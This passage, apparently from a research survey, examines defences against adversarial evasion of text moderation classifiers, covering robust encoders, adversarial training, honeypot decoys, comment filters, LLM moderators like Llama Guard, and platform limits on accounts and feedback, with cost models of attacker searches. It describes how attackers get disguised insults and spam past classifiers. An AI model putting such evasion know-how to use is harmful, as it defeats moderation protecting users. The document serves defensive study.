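The network trained on words from 157 languages, most of them with up to four random typos. It learned to give different versions of the same word similar vectors and to keep the vectors of different words apart.

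Bursztein and colleagues tested RETVec in a small BERT model that classifies news items. Three character-editing attacks, including TextBugger and DeepWordBug, succeeded 45% of the time on average, compared with 71% when the same model used SentencePiece, a common tokeniser. The attacks ran against the finished model, so they could search for edits that still worked. Without RETVec's small network, which is trained on typos, the rate was 46%, so nearly all of the protection came from how RETVec encodes characters.

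RETVec did not reduce accuracy on unaltered text. Across four datasets and three types of model, average accuracy was 88.0% with RETVec and 85.8% with SentencePiece. The main drawback is that the platform has to retrain its classifier with the new encoder.

Google (2023) reports that RETVec improved the spam detection rate of Gmail's classifier by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the model's use of specialised processors by 83%. The 38% is easy to misread. According to Bursztein and colleagues, it is the share of previously missed spam that the new model caught, and detection as a whole rose by only about 0.51 percentage points. Together these figures show how much spam the old model missed:

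0.51 ÷ 0.38 = 1.3%

Detection therefore rose from about 98.7% to 99.2%, which amounts to a lot of extra spam caught for a service as large as Gmail. 0.8% of legitimate emails were flagged by mistake.

Google's results for RETVec are the best evidence in this area that a text defence works in a real product, although Google also built RETVec. The detection test used Google's own collection of emails, whose senders could not yet have reacted to RETVec. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement would last once spammers adapted.

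### Training on attacked texts

In adversarial training, the defender attacks their own classifier and adds the altered texts, with the correct labels, to its training data. Le and colleagues did this with human spellings from 34 million news comments, a separate collection from the one used for the attack. The success rate of attacks using human spellings against BERT fell from 75% to 35%.

The attacker did not know which spellings the defender had used in retraining, but could query the retrained model and choose spellings it had not learned. The defence helped much less when the attacker could also use TextBugger's edits. In that case, it reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 72% on toxic comments and from 88% to 67% on cyberbullying.

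Le and colleagues also trained a classifier on the sounds of words instead of their spelling. Misspellings written by people usually keep the sound, and they fooled this classifier only about 10% of the time. But TextBugger's edits often change the sound, and the combined attack succeeded on 86% of toxic comments and 92% of cyberbullying, slightly higher rates than against ordinary BERT. A defence designed for one kind of edit can therefore make a classifier more vulnerable to another.

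### Switching off attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the parts of a toxicity classifier that an attack exploits. In BERT and RoBERTa, which each have 144 attention heads, they switched off one head at a time and measured how this changed the model's errors on ordinary and attacked texts. On Wikipedia comments, switching off a single head raised accuracy on attacked texts from almost zero to about 50% for BERT and 70% for RoBERTa.

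They then compared switching off two heads with two kinds of adversarial training. One shifts the word vectors during training in the direction that raises the loss, and the other adds attacked texts to the training data. Each table cell shows accuracy on ordinary texts, then on attacked texts. ToxiGen is the collection of machine-written statements about minority groups.

| Model and texts | No defence | Two heads off | Training with shifted vectors | Training on attacked texts |
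|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia comments | 94.9% / 0% | 94.7% / 66% | 95.0% / 43% | 88.7% / 66% |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia comments | 94.5% / 0% | 93.9% / 73% | 94.9% / 69% | 83.6% / 59% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% / 0% | 81.4% / 29% | 83.2% / 35% | 82.9% / 45% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% / 0% | 85.5% / 30% | 86.9% / 39% | 86.5% / 59% |

Switching off two heads needs no retraining and lowers accuracy on unaltered Wikipedia comments by less than one percentage point. But only 7.9% of those comments were toxic, so a model can miss many toxic ones and still have high accuracy.

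Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the test with different proportions of toxic comments. For RoBERTa, switching off the heads cost 1.7 points of ordinary accuracy when 10% of the comments were toxic and 36.9 points when 90% were. If *T* is the loss on toxic comments and *H* the loss on harmless ones, then

0.1 × *T* + 0.9 × *H* = 1.7

0.9 × *T* + 0.1 × *H* = 36.9

The solution is *T* ≈ 41 and *H* ≈ −3. The altered model therefore misses about 41 more of every 100 toxic comments, even without an attack, but does slightly better on harmless ones.

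The same calculation for attacked comments gives a gain of about 97 points on harmless comments and almost none on toxic ones. For BERT the gains are about 74 points and zero. The attack had mostly made harmless comments look toxic, and with the heads off, the model labelled them harmless again. Turning the heads off does not stop a harasser whose insult the model has already labelled harmless. The results are somewhat better on ToxiGen, where the gain on toxic texts is about 14 points for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa.

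Both kinds of training also have drawbacks. Training on attacked texts cut RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary Wikipedia comments to 83.6%. That error rate means the model wrongly flagged at least about 9% of harmless comments, even if it missed every toxic one. Training with shifted vectors was unstable on the same collection, and the table shows only its best result. One more pass through the training data cut BERT's accuracy on attacked texts from 43% to 11%.

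Furniturewala and Zubiaga used the original models to prepare the attacked texts for the head test, so the attacker did not adapt to the altered model. Someone with access to that model could run the attack again and would probably find other weaknesses.

### Planting decoys for triggers

None of the spelling defences work against universal triggers, because these consist of correctly spelt words. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, tested a spelling-based detector on triggers, and it did little better than guessing. Their own method, DARCY, is based on the honeypot, a decoy that security engineers set up to attract attackers.

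The defender picks some decoy words for each label, such as "queen gambit" for positive reviews. The defender then adds these words to a sample of negative reviews and trains the classifier to label those reviews positive, which creates a deliberate weakness. An attacker who uses gradients to search for a trigger will probably find this weakness first, because it changes the label easily. The defender also trains a second model to recognise the pattern that decoy words produce inside the classifier. This model can also catch triggers that only resemble the decoys.

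Le and colleagues tested DARCY against attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

- An attacker who didn't know about the decoys almost always fell for them, and DARCY wrongly flagged less than 1% of ordinary texts on average.
- Another attacker avoided the 20 most promising words at each step of the search. With five decoys per label, DARCY still caught 85% to 100% of the triggers, and wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 9.3% of ordinary texts.
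- A third attacker knew about the decoys and built a copy of the detector to test triggers on. Detection fell almost to zero with one decoy per label, but stayed above 98% with ten or more.
- When the attacker had the real detector, detection fell sharply however many decoys there were.

The defence therefore depends on keeping the detector secret, which is realistic for a platform that runs its own models. A bigger problem is that most outsiders would search for triggers on a substitute model. A substitute copied from the platform's classifier would inherit some of the decoys, but one trained only on public data would contain none, so the search would not be steered towards them.

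False alarms would also be a serious problem on a platform where triggers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million posts contain a trigger, and DARCY catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 90 attacks and about 20,000 ordinary posts. Few platforms would accept that many false alarms when there is so little evidence that real attackers use triggers.

### Removing suspicious comments

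A platform can also reject text that looks altered without trying to recover the original wording. Le and colleagues tested such a filter in the MALCOM study, on comments meant to make false-news detectors label articles as real. Before the detector processed an article, the filter removed every comment in which Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser flagged more than one suspicious word. It also removed comments that scored lower for relevance to the article than the article's title, with a small margin of 0.05.

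The filter blocked most of the edited comments. The paper reports that HotFlip's success rate dropped by around 66% and TextBugger's by around 68%, but doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative reductions. Against the detector used to prepare the comments, HotFlip had succeeded 88% of the time and TextBugger 86%, averaged over both collections. If the drops are measured from these rates, the remaining success rates would be as follows.

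| Attack | Before the filter | After, if the drop is in points | After, if the drop is a proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 88% | 22% | 30% |
| TextBugger | 86% | 18% | 28% |

Either way, the success rates of both attacks fell by more than half. The remaining rates seem too low, though, because the detectors labelled 42% to 53% of articles as real even without an added comment. Le and colleagues presumably counted an attack as failed whenever the filter removed the comment, regardless of how the detector then labelled the article.

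MALCOM's fluent comments kept the highest success rate under the filter on both collections. This is partly because MALCOM's style module prepares its comments for such a filter, while HotFlip and TextBugger did nothing to avoid it.

The filter also removed about a third of the genuine comments that Le and colleagues had copied from other articles. MALCOM's comments had fewer spelling problems than these genuine ones. People write informally on social networks, so a filter that penalises informal writing will favour well-spelled machine-generated comments over carelessly written genuine ones.

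Suppose ten of every 1,000 comments on a platform are malicious. Even if the filter caught all ten, it would also remove about 330 of the 990 genuine ones, or 33 for every malicious comment. Malicious comments would have to make up a quarter of the total before the filter removed as many of them as genuine ones. A stricter limit on misspellings would remove even more genuine comments, while a looser one would let more edited comments through.

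Training a detector for one particular attack hardly helped. Le and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish comments generated by MALCOM from human ones, and it was right only 68% of the time. They estimate that it would remove around 70% of MALCOM's comments and 30% of human ones. The classifier also needs examples of the attack in advance, and an attacker could retrain MALCOM to get past it.

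The damage depends on what the platform does with a suspicious comment. In an added-comment attack, the platform can leave the comment on the page and exclude it only from the evidence about the article. This wouldn't affect the person who wrote it, but the detector would lose a third of its genuine evidence. When the platform has to judge the comment itself, such as a possible insult, misspellings are a better reason to check it again than to delete it.

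### Do language models make character edits obsolete?

Large language models have processed so much informal writing that they can often understand a misspelt insult without a separate correction step. Older models were less dependable. Seth and colleagues asked GPT-3 to recover words written with look-alike characters, and it did worse on their wide range of look-alikes, which people could still read, than on VIPER's.

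Newer models do much better. In the 2026 comparison of thirteen moderation systems, DeepWordBug's edits had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The test sentences were very short, but simple character edits probably don't help an attacker much against a good language model.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga changed whole words in texts to fool BERT and RoBERTa, then tested the same texts on Llama Guard 2. Among the toxic statements from ToxiGen, 31% to 42% of the attacks transferred. The overall success rate was low, but it includes attacks on harmless texts. Attackers do even better when they can query the target model and rewrite whole posts, as in *EvoHarmBench*.

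A language model can also miss ordinary abuse that its rules don't cover. Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of toxic Wikipedia comments before any attack, and an attacker would not need to alter the ones it missed.

The cost of using language models depends greatly on the model. Suppose a platform checks 100 million posts a day, and each check takes 500 tokens of input, including the platform's rules, and five tokens of output. At Google's and OpenAI's 2025 prices, the bills would be roughly as follows.

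| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per million posts | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 / $0.40 | $52 | $1.9 million |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | $1,300 | $47 million |

The cheaper of the two models was also harder to fool with character edits. A large social network could easily afford it, and it would cost a small forum with 10,000 posts a day about $190 a year.

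Delay may be a bigger obstacle. Llama Guard 2 has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT, so it needs roughly 70 times as much computation per token. It also has to process its instructions with every post. A one-second delay hardly matters for a comment under a news article, but it would be noticeable in a live chat. The platform could publish messages first and check them afterwards, but then other users may see an insult before the model removes it.

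To save money and time, a platform can run a small classifier on every post and send only the doubtful ones to a language model. If it sends 2% of posts, the language model's bill falls by 98%. But this makes character edits useful to attackers again, because if a misspelling causes the small classifier to label an insult harmless, the post never reaches the language model. To catch some of these posts, the platform can also send the language model any post in which the spelling corrector changed a word, but many of those posts will be ordinary informal writing.

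## Defences that limit accounts, attempts and feedback

A platform can make evasion harder without improving its classifier by limiting how many accounts an attacker can use and how many texts they can submit, and by revealing less about each decision. Facebook has combined such measures since at least 2011.

### Four layers at Facebook

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, describe the company's spam defence as a four-layer funnel. Suppose a spammer's script posts 90 versions of the same advertisement.

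The automation layer comes first and detects scripts, browser extensions and similar tools. It is meant to stop attacks that send many queries in a short time, so it may well end the spammer's search within minutes. If it doesn't, the access layer checks how the sender gained the right to post, because most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts. The activity layer then compares the account's behaviour with that of ordinary users, including its speed, mix of actions and connections to other people. The application layer comes last and is the only one that classifies the content itself, for example as hate speech or nudity.

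In their 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues say that few events reach the application layer, where deep learning helps most. The other layers stop so much spam because spammers have to publish many posts quickly. A spammer who patiently imitates an ordinary user can get past the activity layer, but few would find the effort worthwhile. A harasser with a genuine account passes the first three layers without trying, so the classifier is the first real obstacle.

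The layers also make the platform's responses hard to interpret, since a blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer blocked them. If the 40th version of the advertisement disappears because the account was posting too fast, the spammer may blame the wording and discard an edit that would have got past the classifier. An account that looks suspicious, but not enough to block, may get a lower posting limit. A separate component then chooses the response, such as banning the account, removing the post, showing a CAPTCHA (a test to distinguish people from programs) or waiting to see what happens. The same post can therefore get different responses at different times.

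Gmail also combines several systems, including a reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep-learning classifier, according to *Attacks against machine learning*. A spammer therefore has to write one message that gets past them all.

### Limits on posts and limits on violations

A cap on the number of posts does little by itself to stop an attack. X allowed 2,400 posts a day when *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compared platforms' rules. Even with posts spread evenly over the day, an attacker could send 90 in less than an hour.

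Platforms are much stricter about posts that break their rules. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, Meta blocked an account from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. X suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which they guess means five to ten. (Both companies may have changed these rules since.) The researchers therefore propose counting flagged queries, the ones that the classifier labels as bad, separately:

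cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged)

"Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs" estimates that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. In its image experiments, at least half of the queries made by existing label-only attacks were flagged. A redesigned version of one attack approached the classifier's boundary from the permitted side. Against a commercial nudity detector, it needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172, although total queries rose from 225 to 311. If each account allows seven violations, the attacker needs 12 accounts instead of 25.

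Attackers can go too far in replacing flagged queries with unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) points out that some redesigned attacks make about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If each account is lost after ten violations, the flagged queries would use up ten accounts. If each account can post 2,400 times a day, making the unflagged queries in one day would take about 400 accounts. Even a generous cap on posts therefore limits how far attackers can substitute unflagged queries for flagged ones.

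TextBugger does not have this option because it starts from the full insult and changes one word at a time, so nearly every version before the last is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues call attacks that start from the original text and follow a score "blatantly non-stealthy". *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even the redesigned attacks would probably be noticed, because a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

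Counting violations can also hurt honest users. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless comments, someone who writes 50 comments a day collects one violation a day and reaches seven within a week. A platform can reduce this by counting only decisions it is very confident about, or by letting violations expire, but both give an attacker more attempts.

### Connecting accounts and similar posts

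Attackers can get around a limit on each account by opening more accounts. Stein, Chen and Mangla reported in *Facebook Immune System* (2011) that attackers were already doing this on Facebook. The platform then has to work out which accounts the same attacker controls, for example from shared internet addresses or similar behaviour.

An attacker with 13 accounts that each survive seven posts has just enough posts for 90 queries. If the platform links all 13 accounts after banning the third, the search ends after 21 posts. In *Deep Entity Classification*, Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021) describe a machine-learning system that Facebook built to find abusive accounts, and stress that such a system must rely on features attackers can't easily manipulate.

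Stein and colleagues give the example of phishers who sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts. When Facebook began filtering these messages, the phishers disguised the text with punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook then used spam reports, internet addresses and the unusual disguises themselves as evidence. The phishers could easily change their wording, but to change their addresses they needed networks of infected computers or proxies, which pass on traffic and hide where it came from.

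An attacker who tries many edits to find one that works also produces many nearly identical posts. A platform can detect these by splitting each post into overlapping groups of three words and counting how many groups two posts share. A 55-word comment has 53 such groups. Changing one word alters at most three of them, so at least 94% stay the same. Even after six one-word changes, at least 66% still match the original. If the platform compares posts across accounts, it can detect the similarity even when the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts.

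Comparing posts by their groups of three words works less well when a language model rephrases whole sentences, because few of those groups stay the same. It also flags jokes, song lyrics and campaign slogans that many people copy for innocent reasons. A platform would do better to slow down accounts that post similar text than to treat the similarity as proof of an attack.

### What an account costs

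Most platforms require a new user to enter a code sent by text message. Suppliers with thousands of SIM cards sell these verifications openly, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the prices. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025.

| Platform | Average price of one verification |
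|---|---|
| Meta | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

Prices depend heavily on the phone number's country. The average across platforms was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo identification. COTSI's *Methodology* gives a typical price of about 50 cents. The index weights prices by the number of verifications on sale, so a supplier with a large, cheap stock pulls the average down.

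An account can cost more than a single verification because some verifications fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big supplier and more than 90% with another. If the buyer also pays for failures, a 10-cent verification that works 21% of the time comes to 48 cents per account. Much of the difference in success rates comes from the type of phone number, because many platforms now block the virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk.

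Even so, Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

A new account also has few connections, so few people may see its posts. Hijacked accounts are more valuable because their owners' friends trust them. Ready-made accounts with some standing cost much more than a text message. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a seller offering "high trust" Google Ads accounts for £5 to €300.

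### Pricing three attacks

A simple model combines these costs:

cost = seed text + labour + (submissions needed ÷ submissions an account survives) × price of an account

To try to get an insult past a classifier, an attacker could run the 90-query TextBugger search, guess with up to three attempts, or prepare a text on a substitute model and post it once. In all three cases, the seed text takes no effort to obtain because the attacker already has a message.

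Nobody outside the platform knows how many test posts an account can make before it is banned, so the figures in the first column below are assumptions. Seven is the number of violations that Debenedetti and colleagues allow per account. Twenty is the number of posts after which Salmani and colleagues expect X to ban an account if half the posts are flagged.

The labour costs are also assumptions, based on five minutes to set up an account, one minute to post a text and check the result, and a wage of $15 an hour. An account then costs $1.35, including 10 cents for verification, and each post costs 25 cents. The number of accounts is rounded up to a whole number.

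| Posts an account survives | Accounts for the search | Search, 90 posts | Guess, 3 posts | Transferred text, 1 post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | $144.00 | $4.80 | $1.60 |
| 7 | 13 | $40.05 | $2.10 | $1.60 |
| 20 | 5 | $29.25 | $2.10 | $1.60 |
| 100 | 1 | $23.85 | $2.10 | $1.60 |

If accounts are banned after one post instead of 100, the search costs six times as much, the guess costs a little more than twice as much, and the transferred text costs the same. Limiting attempts affects the guess only if the limit is below three, and few platforms would ban people that quickly for ordinary insults.

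If accounts survive seven posts, the search costs about 19 times as much as a set of three guesses. Even if the search always worked, guessing would cost less per success if more than about one in 19 sets succeeded. This comparison understates the cost of the search, because platforms rarely show the scores that TextBugger needs, and a search that sees only labels might need several hundred posts.

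Verification is a very small part of these costs. Verifying the 13 accounts for the search cost $1.30, and almost all of the remaining $38.75 is labour. A script that opened the accounts and sent the posts would remove most of that labour, so an attacker who already had the script would pay little more than $1.30. Detecting automation can therefore raise the cost of a search much more than requiring another verification by text message.

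The price of accounts matters more if the attacker needs established ones. Assuming a price of $5, no setup time and seven posts per account, the search would cost $87.50, the guess $5.75 and the transferred text $5.25.

The model covers only one successful post, but a spammer can often reuse the same disguise. A $40 search for a working spelling adds four cents to the cost of each advertisement if the spelling works in 1,000 of them, but $4 if the platform blocks it after ten. How quickly a platform reacts to a successful attack can therefore matter as much as how many failed attempts it allows.

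### Hiding and delaying the answer

Evtimov and colleagues recommend that a system stop processing an attacker's inputs and stop revealing its responses after several wrong inputs. Facebook was already concealing some decisions in 2011 by letting suspected phishers see their own messages while hiding them from everyone else, including the intended victims.

Attackers can use a second account to check whether a post has appeared. Stein and colleagues mention "subverting attack canaries", which presumably means deceiving such test accounts. If a platform links the two accounts, it can show the post to both and hide it from everyone else. Demotion is harder to detect than hiding, because a post may reach few readers for many reasons. The attacker would have to compare the reach of many posts, and each post risks being counted as a violation.

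Unreliable answers harm a long search more than a short one. Suppose one answer in ten is misleading, perhaps because another layer removed the post or a reviewer made a mistake. The chance that every answer is correct is

- 0.9³ = 73% for three attempts;
- 0.9⁹⁰ = 0.008%, or about one in 13,000, for 90 attempts.

A search can tolerate some wrong answers, but the attacker can't tell which ones they are without submitting the same texts again.

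Delaying the platform's answers is a weaker defence. If each answer took an hour, 90 posts sent one after another would take almost four days. But TextBugger can measure every word's importance at once, because these queries don't depend on one another. With enough accounts, an attacker could finish in about eight rounds, or eight hours, though dozens of nearly identical posts would appear at the same time. Delaying publication also affects every honest user, and delaying removal leaves the insult visible for longer.

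### Rehearsing somewhere else

None of these limits apply while an attacker tests texts on another system. The 90 queries that might use up 13 accounts on a social network take seconds on some commercial classification services, and an attacker with a substitute model does not need to query the target at all. Debenedetti and colleagues call transferred attacks "perfectly stealthy" for this reason, but these attacks fail more often. In the TextBugger experiments, roughly one text in three fooled a service it was not prepared for. At $1.60 per attempt, each success would cost about $4.80 plus the cost of preparing the text, still far less than searching on the platform.

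An attacker who trains a substitute classifier on the platform's own answers needs examples of both permitted and forbidden posts, so the platform would flag many of them. Limits on violations therefore make it harder to copy a platform's classifier, but they can't prevent someone from training a substitute on public data.

An attack that needs very few attempts can also stay within the limits. The visual method of Yang and colleagues used only three queries per text. A rule that suspends accounts after seven violations would not have interfered with three attempts, though a live platform's other defences might have stopped some of the posts.

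Platforms can make it less useful for attackers to rehearse by training on private data, adding their own checks to a commercial service, or changing the classifier often. A service can also look for sequences of similar queries from one customer. Evtimov and colleagues cite a proposal to detect and block queries that seem intended to estimate a gradient. But the service can't detect tests that attackers run on their own computers, and it has to let genuine customers test abusive text.

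### Reports, reviewers and retraining

When an attacker tests a text in advance and posts it only once, from an established account, the platform has very little activity to count. Readers may then be the platform's best source of information. Facebook's 2011 system used spam reports and indirect signs such as users deleting a post or rejecting a friend request. It combined these signals with a simple message classifier to find infected accounts, whose friends were marking many of the accounts' messages as spam.

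Attackers can also file false reports to get other people's posts removed. Stein and colleagues say that Facebook countered this by considering each reporter's reputation and limiting how often people could report. Reports are less useful when readers welcome the content, because a group that enjoys a disguised slur is unlikely to report it.

Human reviewers can understand a misspelling that a classifier missed, but only if the post reaches them. As Meta moves to AI-first enforcement, an insult that the classifier labels harmless with high confidence may never reach a reviewer unless somebody reports it. Reviewers also make mistakes, as a TikTok reviewer did with election advertisements.

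Once a platform finds disguised posts that got past its filters, it can add them to its training data or immediately block similar ones. Facebook designed its system so that engineers could load new rules and models without restarting it. In one phishing attack, the number of messages grew for hours before the system detected the attack in the eighth hour and began returning accounts to their owners.

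Stein and colleagues argue that speed can matter more than accuracy. They would rather accept a 2% false-positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than wait a day for a 1% rate, by which time it affects 100,000. The argument is convincing for phishing, which spreads through the accounts it captures. A single insult doesn't spread that way, so the platform has less reason to accept more mistakes to act faster.

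### What EU law requires platforms to reveal

Concealing decisions also harms honest users, who can't challenge a removal they don't know about. The Digital Services Act largely protects them. Its recitals, the explanations that precede the articles, count "shadow banning" and demotion as restrictions on visibility. Under Article 17, as published by the Council of the European Union, a platform must give its reasons no later than the date the restriction takes effect, so it can't simply delay the notice to confuse an attacker.

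The notice has to state the type of restriction, the facts behind it, the law or rule that the post allegedly broke and any use of automation. Knowing whether automation was used helps an evader, because another spelling might work if software detected the post but probably won't if another user reported it. The notice also removes much of the uncertainty about whether a post is hidden or merely unpopular.

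However, Article 17 doesn't expressly require the platform to reveal a score, a threshold or the words that led to the decision. It requires information that is "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and detailed enough for the user to seek redress. A notice that names the rule against harassment may meet this standard without showing which word to disguise. The attacker then learns the label and its category, which helps with guessing but doesn't provide the scores that TextBugger needs.

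The exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content" lets platforms keep some information from spammers. According to a recital, it covers content spread through intentional manipulation of the service, particularly with bots or fake accounts. It doesn't seem to cover non-commercial abuse, such as harassment or political falsehoods spread by a network of fake accounts. A small business that the platform mistakes for a spammer may also receive no notice, and so may not realise it has anything to complain about.

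The law also limits some forms of probing. Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and to stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The warning is fair to someone who made an honest mistake, but an attacker can use it as a cue to switch accounts.

Keeping removals secret from users does very little to protect the platform, because an attacker can check whether a post is visible from a second account, which costs about 10 cents to verify. Honest users who don't think to check lose the chance to appeal. An attacker can't easily detect demotion without a notice, so the duty to give reasons removes a defence that could have made an attacker's long search much less reliable.
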